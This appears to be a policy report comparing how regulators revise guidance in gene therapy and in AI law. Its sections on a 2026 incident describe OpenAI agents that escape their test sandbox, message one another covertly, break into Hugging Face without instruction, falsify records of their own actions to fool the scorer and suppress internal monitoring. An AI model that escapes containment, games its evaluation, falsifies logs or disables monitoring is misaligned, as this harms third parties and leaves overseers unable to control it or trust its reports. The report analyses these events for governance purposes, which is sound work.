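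After the hold, Regenxbio began to scan patients' spines as well as their brains. The scans showed a small nodule or cyst in the spines of five patients who had received RGX-121, and FDA ordered a second hold on the therapy, which the company announced in August (CGTLive's *FDA Places New Clinical Hold On RGX-121 for Hunter Syndrome* (2026)). Radiologists think the growths are probably benign. Doctors don't normally scan the spines of people with this disease, so nobody knows how common such growths are without gene therapy.

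The five patients had received RGX-121 about three to six years earlier. FDA recommends up to five years of follow-up for AAV, and PharmTech's *Must-Knows from the RGX-121 Hold* (2026) notes that the company's follow-up study also ends five years after treatment. If the growths prove to be related to the therapy, five years of follow-up will look too short.

FDA and the researchers relied on quite different things at each step:

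| Step | What it relied on |
|---|---|
| FDA learns of the second French leukaemia | Fischer's willingness to report it promptly |
| FDA stops trials in 2002, 2003 and 2026 | The binding regulation on clinical holds |
| Sponsors plan years of follow-up | Advice and guidance, with a possible hold behind them |
| Sponsors report new harms found during follow-up | The binding IND regulation |
| Regenxbio scans patients' spines | The company's own plan, adopted after a hold |

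### FDA's 2026 drafts

FDA has lately moved faster. In May 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported that they had treated a baby with a gene-editing medicine made for him alone. A normal trial can't test a medicine with only one possible patient. FDA officials described a new approach for such medicines in a medical journal that November, and the agency published draft guidance on it in February 2026, nine months after the doctors' report.

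Ropes & Gray's *Rare Disease in Focus at FDA New Draft Guidance* (2026) explains that the approach requires a therapy to target the known root cause of the disease. The first trial in people could then provide the main evidence for approval, whereas companies usually need several trials. If doctors know well how the disease develops without treatment, the trial might compare patients with their own earlier condition instead of with an untreated group. FDA changed what evidence it expected to accept but not the legal standard for approval. The notice in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) gave the public until April 27 to comment.

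More drafts followed:

- In April, FDA recommended ways to use modern DNA sequencing to check whether a gene editor has cut in the wrong place. FDA's *Guidance supports framework for accelerating development of individualized therapies* presents this as an addition to guidance from January 2024.
- In June, FDA described when a sponsor can reuse knowledge from earlier products and skip some of the usual tests.
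- In October, it proposed a way to handle several variants of an individualised gene-editing product under one IND, according to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, describes it as an approval framework for therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease.

The October draft seems to address a gap that two former FDA officials, former commissioner Scott Gottlieb and Maarika Kimbrell, pointed out in March. They wanted to know whether FDA would treat variants as one product or as separate medicines (Craven, 2026, *Former officials propose changes to FDA's plausible mechanism pathway*). Supporters of guidance hope that an agency will respond to a question like this as quickly as within seven months.

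The company with the liver treatment would rather use its data from a similar virus than run a new biodistribution study, and the June draft could help it do that. Tobolowsky (2026) explains in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge* that a sponsor may be able to reuse such data if the virus's outer shell is similar and the remaining differences shouldn't much affect how the gene works. FDA wrote the draft mainly for genome editing but said that parts of it may apply to other gene therapies.

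However, FDA had another reason to write the June draft besides advances in the science. It had promised guidance on this subject in an agreement with industry about the fees that companies pay to fund its reviews, according to RAPS's *FDA aims to speed gene therapy development with prior scientific knowledge guidance*. An agency's commitment to publish guidance may be as useful as its freedom to revise it.

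FDA also issued all four documents first as drafts. The 2006 follow-up guidance took 15 months to finalise, the 2020 version took 18, and the answers on cell and gene therapy took 21. If the February draft also took 21 months, it would become final in November 2027. Companies often follow drafts, so the delay matters less than it seems to.

New guidance also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will change their decisions. Ropes & Gray note that in the previous year FDA had declined to approve several therapies supported by the kind of evidence the February draft describes. About two weeks before publishing that draft, FDA refused to license RGX-121, partly because it doubted that the control groups were comparable. FDA may have been right, because a flexible standard still allows it to reject weak evidence. But Tobolowsky, a lawyer who advises sponsors, has seen reviewers default to "no" when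 a company tries to rely on existing knowledge. He expects the June draft to succeed only if reviewers accept it.

FDA left some of the new flexibility undefined. In June it said it was open to reconsidering how long sponsors must follow patients. PhRMA, the drug industry's lobby group, replied that FDA had given no process or criteria for doing so (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Industry asks FDA to expand prior knowledge guidance*).

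### A software policy that FDA never finished

FDA's policy on medical software is Cortez's main example of neglected guidance. FDA published a draft in 1987 and revised it in 1989, when hospital computers were usually kept in back rooms. It intended to leave some software largely unregulated if a competent person would check the output before it affected a patient. FDA never finalised the policy and withdrew the draft in 2005, having concluded that software had become too varied and complex for a single policy.

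For about 17 years, companies had an unfinished document about a technology that had changed almost completely. FDA could have revised it at any time without notice and comment. It did not publish guidance on mobile medical apps until 2013, when people were already using them. Similarly, FDA revised the antibody document three times in 13 years and then left it unchanged for 29. The agency could easily have revised either document, but it was not required to.

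A binding rule from 1987 would probably have done more harm, but an outdated draft still causes problems for companies because they can't tell whether the agency stands by it.

### How long binding rules take

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 federal rules it examined had taken about four years on average, ranging from roughly one year to almost 14. In 2012 it found that the workplace safety standards OSHA issued over three decades had taken more than seven years on average. GAO counted from when the agency began work, so these figures include research and internal argument before a proposal. The political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee have found less delay than critics of rulemaking usually assume, partly because most rules are less contentious than the ones people study.

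Comparisons of speed depend heavily on the starting point. FDA's regulation on guidance, finalized in 2000, took seven months from proposal to final version, less than half the time the agency needed to finalize either draft of its follow-up guidance. Notice and comment can be quick once an agency has decided what to do. A rule is more likely to be delayed before the proposal, when officials have to build a case that will survive in court, or to fail afterwards, when somebody sues.

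FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs itself, shows the second problem. Some genetic tests for cancer risk are of this kind. FDA had long maintained that it could regulate these tests but mostly chose not to. It issued draft guidance in 2014 and shelved it in 2016. It proposed a binding rule in October 2023 and published the final version in May 2024, again after seven months. In March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down because, in his view, Congress had never given FDA authority over tests that laboratories provide as a service. The first group of new duties was due to start that May.

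The rule failed because FDA lacked the power to issue it, so guidance on the same subject would have had no legal authority behind it either. A US agency that tried to regulate frontier AI under an old statute would run the same risk, however quickly it wrote the rule.

On January 18, 2001, two days before a new president took office, FDA proposed a rule to make gene therapy safety data public, which NIH's working group had asked it to finish. Sponsors of gene therapy trials would have had to give FDA copies of their safety reports and other documents that it could release, with patients' names and trade secrets removed. FDA does not appear to have ever issued a final rule, and no court reviewed the proposal. Almost 26 years later, information in an investigational new drug application (IND) is still generally confidential.

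The disclosure rule is the best example here of a rule that failed to keep up, but FDA could not have used guidance instead because it needed to change a binding confidentiality regulation. An agency that prefers guidance therefore sometimes still has to amend a rule first.

### Updating AI guidance and AI law

NIST published its main AI guidance, the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, in January 2023 to help organizations find, measure and manage the risks of AI systems. It added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and planned a formal review of the framework by 2028. NIST moved faster with its draft advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models, which it published in July 2024 and revised six months later. The framework for federal review of frontier models came faster still, because Trump's order gave officials 60 days.

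The European Commission said it would review the EU's Code of Practice at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The review can start earlier if the technology or the available standards change.

The AI Act has already been changed, although supporters of guidance would expect a statute to be the slowest part of the system to change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, and some would be delayed until as late as December 2027. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe the package containing these changes, the Digital Omnibus, as widely disputed but recently adopted, so the process took less than a year. The proposal did not change the start date for the duties on general-purpose models.

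The delay happened because companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and the standards weren't ready. The Commission had asked the standards bodies for them in May 2023. Those bodies work by consensus among many experts and companies, and amending the statute proved quicker than finishing the non-binding standards it relied on. However, postponing a duty is much easier than writing a new one, and whether changes like this weaken protection is a separate question.

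Deckenbrunnen and colleagues list two tools that let the Commission make some changes without a new statute: a delegated act, which changes specified parts of the law under a power granted in advance, and an implementing act, which sets out how to apply the law. The Commission can use a delegated act to change the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more. The Commission can also designate a particular model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities, without changing the threshold.

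California has no equivalent shortcut. If legislators agreed at once with the Department of Technology's first recommendation on SB 53, due in January 2027, they could pass a bill that summer, and it would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislatures can move faster when the governor and the main sponsors have already made a deal, but an agency can't count on that. New York's legislature moved faster this way when it rewrote the RAISE Act before the act took effect.

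The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. At fourfold growth, the largest models would go from the EU's threshold to California's, which is ten times higher, in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, including some that are no longer near the frontier. California's revenue test spares small companies most of that burden. The more serious problem is that better training methods let developers reach a dangerous capability with less computing power. A model could then fall below the threshold and escape the main duties until the law changed. The Commission's power to designate individual models is useful mostly because it can cover such a model without a change in the law.

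### Compared with the time between models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, about two and a half months later. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.4 in March, just under three months later. At one release every two and a half months, a company would have released six models in the 15 months FDA took to finalise its 2006 follow-up guidance, and seven between NIST's framework and its supplement.

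No agency is likely to revise general documents that often, and it may not need to. Many releases are modest improvements, and a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons stays useful until all models pass it, all fail it, or developers find a better way to draw out what a model can do. An agency could tell developers about such a problem directly, as FDA did with its 15-year follow-up, and update the published guidance later. For a sudden danger, it would need an order like the clinical hold, the only government response in the table below that was faster than the usual gap between models.

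| What changed | Type | Months |
|---|---|---|
| FDA learns of second leukaemia, then halts US trials | Binding order | Under 1 |
| First leukaemia to final follow-up guidance | Guidance | 51 |
| Follow-up guidance of 2006 to its replacement | Guidance | 158 |
| Report on the baby's treatment to FDA's draft | Draft guidance | 9 |
| FDA software policy, first draft to withdrawal | Draft guidance | Over 200 |
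| Laboratory test rule, proposal to final version | Binding rule | 7 |
| Laboratory test rule, final version to court defeat | Binding rule | 11 |
| Average of the 16 rules GAO examined | Binding rules | About 48 |
| Gene therapy disclosure proposal | Binding rule | Over 300, apparently never finished |
| NIST's AI framework to its generative AI supplement | Guidance | 18 |
| Planned review of the EU Code | Voluntary code | At most 24 |
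| Digital Omnibus, proposal to adoption | Binding law | Under 12 |
| Time between leading models from one developer, early 2026 | – | 2 to 3 |

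## How well AI developers keep voluntary commitments and legal duties

Frequent revision makes guidance more useful only if developers follow the current version, and an agency needs to hear about accidents to revise it sensibly. Researchers have scored AI developers against promises they made to governments in 2023 and 2024. There is less evidence on legal duties because California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the European Commission could not enforce the EU's duties until August 2026.

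### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to guard against theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

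In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording, such as whether a company lets only relevant staff access the model weights. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

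The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other companies.

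The overall average somewhat overstates how well companies kept their commitments. They scored highest on the promise to help people identify AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 percent, but half of the 16 companies don't make audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to about 47 percent.

The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.) A company could score zero without being careless, since it may have had good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, and some of the signers mostly don't develop models. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points from what they published, so other developers could probably have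 disclosed more.

Every company published what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the federal testing centre now called CAISI access to their models. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This fits Parrillo's finding that companies are more likely to follow guidance when they have another reason to do so.

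The scoring was generous in some ways. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse undetectable. The promise was too vague to support a stricter test, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct undermined it.

It is also unclear how much the commitments changed what companies do. The first seven signers averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the promises. They suggest that companies report what they have done six months after making a commitment, and in particular what they would not have done otherwise.

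### The Seoul commitments and what came after

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. This promise is easier to check. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 had published a framework by the end of 2025.

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, scored those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best parts of all 12 would have scored only 52 percent. Companies generally didn't put a number on the risk they would accept, or say which capabilities would make them pause development. The scores measure the quality of what companies promised, so a company with a poor framework may follow it perfectly.

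A company can also keep all its current promises by dropping the difficult ones. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety, found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

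Outsiders can't tell how many developers take part in the federal review scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026. Even a full list of submitted models would not show which ones were missing, because the criteria for inclusion are secret. There is also no record yet of compliance with the September White House accord, because its first deadlines fall on December 31.

### Eleven months of SB 53

SB 53 makes a developer's framework legally binding, but California has no routine way to check whether the developer follows it. Enforcement has depended on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, roughly as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted.

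The first public complaint came within six weeks. In February 2026, Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) described an allegation that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. Intelligibberish is a minor website and the allegation is unproven, but vague frameworks tend to lead to disputes like this one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, complained that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan.

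SB 53 was intended to produce evidence, but by August, after seven months, the legislators responsible for the subject still didn't know how well it was working. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Her remark shows that she didn't have enough evidence to judge, not that companies are breaking the law.

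At least one developer appears to have acted on its own threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. A frontier safety framework should produce decisions like this. But the pause came about a month after OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, so the law may have had little influence on the decision.

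Singer and colleagues wrote in November that California was just beginning to implement SB 53 and still had to decide which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort through incident reports. The state will publish its first annual summary of critical safety incidents in January 2027 at the earliest.

Europe has even less of a record, since the Commission gained its enforcement powers only four months ago. Developers also send much of the relevant evidence to the AI Office in confidence, so an absence of publicly known violations could mean that developers are complying well or that the Office is negotiating with them privately.

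### Why the two records are hard to compare

Comparing the 53 percent for the White House commitments with California's record under SB 53 doesn't show which approach works better. Nobody has calculated a comparable figure for SB 53, and the two cover different groups of companies. SB 53's main duties fall only on a few very large developers, including some of the companies that scored highest on the voluntary commitments.

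The scores also depend on what companies choose to publish, so a careless company with a good communications team can outscore a careful one that publishes little. OpenAI ranked first, but none of the 30 questions covered whether its testing environments were secure. SB 53's penalty for false statements may improve this evidence, but most of it is still self-reported.

### Who hears about an accident

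An agency that revises guidance needs to know what went wrong at every developer, including those that would prefer not to say. The three main reporting schemes give developers quite different deadlines:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible under the AI Act since August 2026 |
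| First report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Later reports | None required | None required | Every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | The state | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |

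Signatories to the Code must report much more about an incident than developers must under California's law. A report under the Code covers the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and what the company did to correct it (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Signatories must also look for incidents, for example in news reports and research papers, and give their customers a way to report them. A report in California must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's own internal use of the model, according to the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack.

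The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline. California, Illinois and New York all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". The law firm O’Melveny lists the four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury
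- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

Under the first of these, a developer would not have to report the theft of its model's weights until somebody got hurt, even if the model were the most capable in the world. By then, officials would already know most of what was in the report. Gene therapy researchers, by contrast, had to report a serious adverse event whether or not the treatment had caused it.

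Other developers see very little of the incident reports that California receives. The state's emergency office can share them with certain officials, but they are exempt from the public records law. From January 2027 the office must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary every year. If a developer reported a new kind of failure in February 2027, its rivals might first read about it in January 2028. The summary would not name the company and might leave out the details they would need to prevent the same failure.

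On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, Cal OES also invites developers to submit their periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries could reveal dangers before an accident, but the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. FDA's confidential gene therapy files posed a similar problem in 1999.

Developers can share warnings voluntarily. By the end of 2024, 7 of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored belonged to a forum that shared information about risks, usually the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing helps the members of these forums, but an agency writing guidance may not hear what they tell one another.

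### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent them from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the agents running on them to an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The agents got out and, between July 11 and July 13, broke into part of Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling them to.

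Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On July 16 it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The company did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI didn't know either. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Staff connected this activity to the attack on July 20 and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. These may or may not have included the EU's AI Office.

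Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it disclosed the attack faster than any of the three schemes would have required. The delay came before that, when staff had been seeing warning signs for weeks. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have and leaving messages for one another. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test but decided not to stop the test, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. On July 5, staff found that an unauthorised user had full control of an internal system. They took the system offline, made repairs, and resumed the tests on July 7.

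A reporting deadline would have helped only if it had run from one of these earlier events. The table gives the date a report would have been due in each case. It uses five days for the EU because the Code sets that limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

| What OpenAI staff had found | 72 hours (New York) | 5 days (EU Code) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26: agents reaching the internet and leaving messages | May 29 | May 31 | June 10 |
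| June 27: alert traced to agents in a hacking test | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
| July 5: takeover of an internal system | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| July 20: link to the attack on Hugging Face | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |

Under a 72-hour or five-day deadline, a report on any of the first three discoveries would have been due before the attack began on July 11. Under California's 15-day deadline, only a report on the first discovery would have been due by then. But New York's law was not yet in force, and it is doubtful that any of the three schemes covered these early events. An early report would also have needed to reach someone with the power to act on it. FDA can stop a trial if a report raises concerns, but California's emergency office can't order a developer to stop a test.

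### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, so of the four kinds of incident, only deception could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, divide the deception category into three tests:

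1. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This must have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
3. It must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the second test, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not to produce deception or an attack on a real company. But KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems closer to the statute's wording.

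They were less sure about the first test, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On August 26, about two weeks after Snow gave his opinion, outside investigators reported that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions and had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records examined. The agents were mainly trying to fool the program that scored their test, so a lawyer could still argue that they were not evading OpenAI's monitoring. The third test remains the hardest to meet, because a costly break-in with no injuries falls far short of a catastrophe.

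This is a lot of legal analysis for a company to do before sending a short form. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or the risk had increased, so the law shouldn't make those findings a condition of reporting. They would require reports on anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous capability or a security failure, even if it harmed nobody. To limit the burden, companies could report less urgent events periodically, in combined reports without names. A regulator with narrow rulemaking powers could adjust the list as people learned which events matter.

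That proposal would produce more reports of little value, which gene therapy researchers complained about in 2000. It still seems worthwhile for AI, because a few large developers can handle the paperwork and voluntary disclosure has been patchy. Anthropic and Meta announced similar incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own. According to Mission Local, Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. After Gelsinger's death, NIH could count the gene therapy reports it had missed, but nobody has such a count for AI developers.

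Some of the people who shaped California's SB 53 now want it to be stronger. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to toughen SB 53 in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But a spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the legislature had not intended SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

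### What METR found and what it could not ask

Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI and outsiders it invited. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

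About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models wanted the answers to the test. METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Guidance based on OpenAI's explanation would advise developers to store the answers more securely, but if METR is right, developers also need to check that each task can be done.

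The investigators had unusually good access, including to more than a thousand full records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. They had far too much material to read and relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to June 26 through July 13, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators agreed not to assess how OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry or what it planned to fix. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic material except a general description of the terms, but METR could say whether it considered any of the removed material important.

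METR also acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with developers, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in again. It wrote that this concern had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stood by its conclusions. FDA, which inspected the Penn institute's records after Gelsinger's death, did not need Penn's goodwill to inspect them again.

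METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff, see complete records and search the training data for earlier cases. A developer could allow this voluntarily, but would be more likely to if a law required it, particularly after an accident that made the company look bad.

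### California's lawsuit

A coalition of state attorneys general, who did not have to accept METR's terms, demanded information from OpenAI in August. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI says an internal prototype escaped its test environment. Officials with better information might have described the incident differently.

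On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and do not mention frontier models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that the company misled the public by claiming to keep such tests under strict control.

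*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct it objects to. That could cost OpenAI far more than the $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53. California's strongest response to the first serious accident of this kind therefore relies on general laws that predate its AI safety law. Supporters of guidance can point out that companies face legal risk even without specific AI rules. But these general laws allow the state to act after the harm, and they didn't require OpenAI to tell anyone about the warnings in May and June.

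OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, and pointed to its technical report, the outside investigation and stronger safeguards. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the claim that OpenAI is not alone, but they don't address the more damaging allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored the warnings.

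Bonta also used OpenAI's later disclosures against it. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. This seems closer to SB 53's category of deception than the Hugging Face attack does, because it involved agents in use within the company and the monitoring itself. Whether OpenAI reported it to the state's emergency office is confidential.

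The lawsuit may make developers more cautious about publishing such findings, because a candid report can be used as evidence. Boone quotes Bonta's complaint that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". If the case goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers can seek the internal records that METR agreed not to examine, including any that show what managers knew in May and June.

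## Who revises guidance, and in which direction

An AI developer can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. Agencies can revise guidance just as freely, so they can weaken it as easily as they can improve it. To judge whether a revision followed evidence or pressure, it helps to know what people knew at the time, who asked for the change, and what replaced the old safeguard. The answers can support opposite conclusions, since scientists who lobby for a looser rule may stand to gain from it and also know more about the risk than anyone else.

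### NIH loosens its Guidelines in 1978

When NIH issued its first Guidelines in 1976, it based them largely on conjecture because there was little evidence about the hazards of splicing DNA. It assigned each kind of experiment to a class of laboratory, up to P4, the strictest. In December 1978 it relaxed many of these requirements.

Much of the pressure came from Europe, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025). In November 1977, an expert committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists, called for a significant relaxation. By then biologists broadly agreed that it was safe to copy genes in K12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. The committee thought NIH was especially overcautious about experiments with virus DNA.

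At least two of the committee's members, Charles Weissmann and Lennart Philipson, had a personal interest in the rules because they had expected to use the new technique themselves. The committee approved Philipson's proposal to put adenovirus DNA into bacteria in a P3 laboratory, while American researchers needed a P4 laboratory for the same work. When NIH held public hearings that December, EMBO's John Tooze argued the committee's case, and the New York Times reported that Europeans were already doing studies that American rules still prevented. Fear of falling behind was a reason to change the rules, but it didn't show that the experiments were safe.

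The scientific argument came from a workshop that NIH and EMBO held at Ascot, England, in January 1978. Virologists there concluded that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and usually less risky. NIH adopted their recommendations with few changes and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should now have to justify them. The organisers had not officially invited Britain's advisory group, which included laboratory workers and members of the public as well as scientists.

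Meanwhile, EMBO was directly testing whether recombinant molecules containing DNA from a mouse virus could infect mouse cells. None was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so. But EMBO's committee discussed these results only in February 1980, 14 months after NIH had changed the Guidelines.

The relaxation still seems justified. The virologists had a good argument that didn't depend on competition, the later test supported it, and RAC continued to review experiments. The old rules also had costs. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory built a high-containment facility in Heidelberg that the relaxation soon made obsolete. But NIH made the change before the most relevant experiment was finished, partly at the urging of people who wanted to do the work. If the virologists had been wrong, the hearings would probably not have revealed it.

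### How RAC's reviews ended

The 2016 decision to narrow RAC's work had better support. NIH had asked the Institute of Medicine whether RAC still needed to review individual gene therapy trials. *Overhaul Recommended for Gene-Therapy Review* (Check Hayden, 2013) reported that researchers had requested the study and that its conclusions favoured those who wanted to end special scrutiny of their field. But the institute also advised NIH to keep public review for trials with new vectors or particular safety concerns, and to let the committee examine other kinds of risky new research in people.

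NIH adopted the narrower role. From 2016, local boards could send a trial to RAC if it met one of these conditions:

- it posed an unknown risk
- its supporting data came from an animal or laboratory model of unknown value
- it used a way of delivering the gene whose toxic effects were poorly understood.

NIH's director could also refer a trial to RAC if the trial raised serious scientific, social or ethical concerns. RAC could still examine new kinds of trials, as it did in June 2016 when it publicly reviewed the first trial of immune cells edited with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool.

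In 2019 NIH went further than the Institute of Medicine had advised and ended RAC's reviews even for novel trials. It also stopped registering new gene therapy trials. NIH and FDA leaders wanted RAC to advise on emerging biotechnologies in general. The case for these changes was reasonable, because gene therapy had become an established field with licensed products and FDA already reviewed the science of each trial. Finch and Gostin think primary oversight by FDA and local boards can work, although they want public deliberation to continue. Gostin's view deserves some weight because he chaired the institute's study, but he is partly judging the results of his own advice.

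Finch and Gostin were responding to an article by Cargill, who argues that the change left ethical questions without a proper forum. Her main example is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. RAC's successor identified it as a possible topic at its first meeting but did not take it up. Finch and Gostin reply that the committee never had the resources to cover every new technology. That explains the omission, but it also suggests that NIH had replaced a working review with an underfunded one.

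The remaining local committees were also changing. Eisenman and colleagues found that outside organisations ran 35 percent of registered biosafety committees in 2019 and 60 percent in 2021. They expect this to make reviews faster and more consistent, though they work for Advarra, a company that sells such reviews. A commercial committee may well have more expertise than a small clinic could assemble, but it depends for its income on the people whose trials it reviews.

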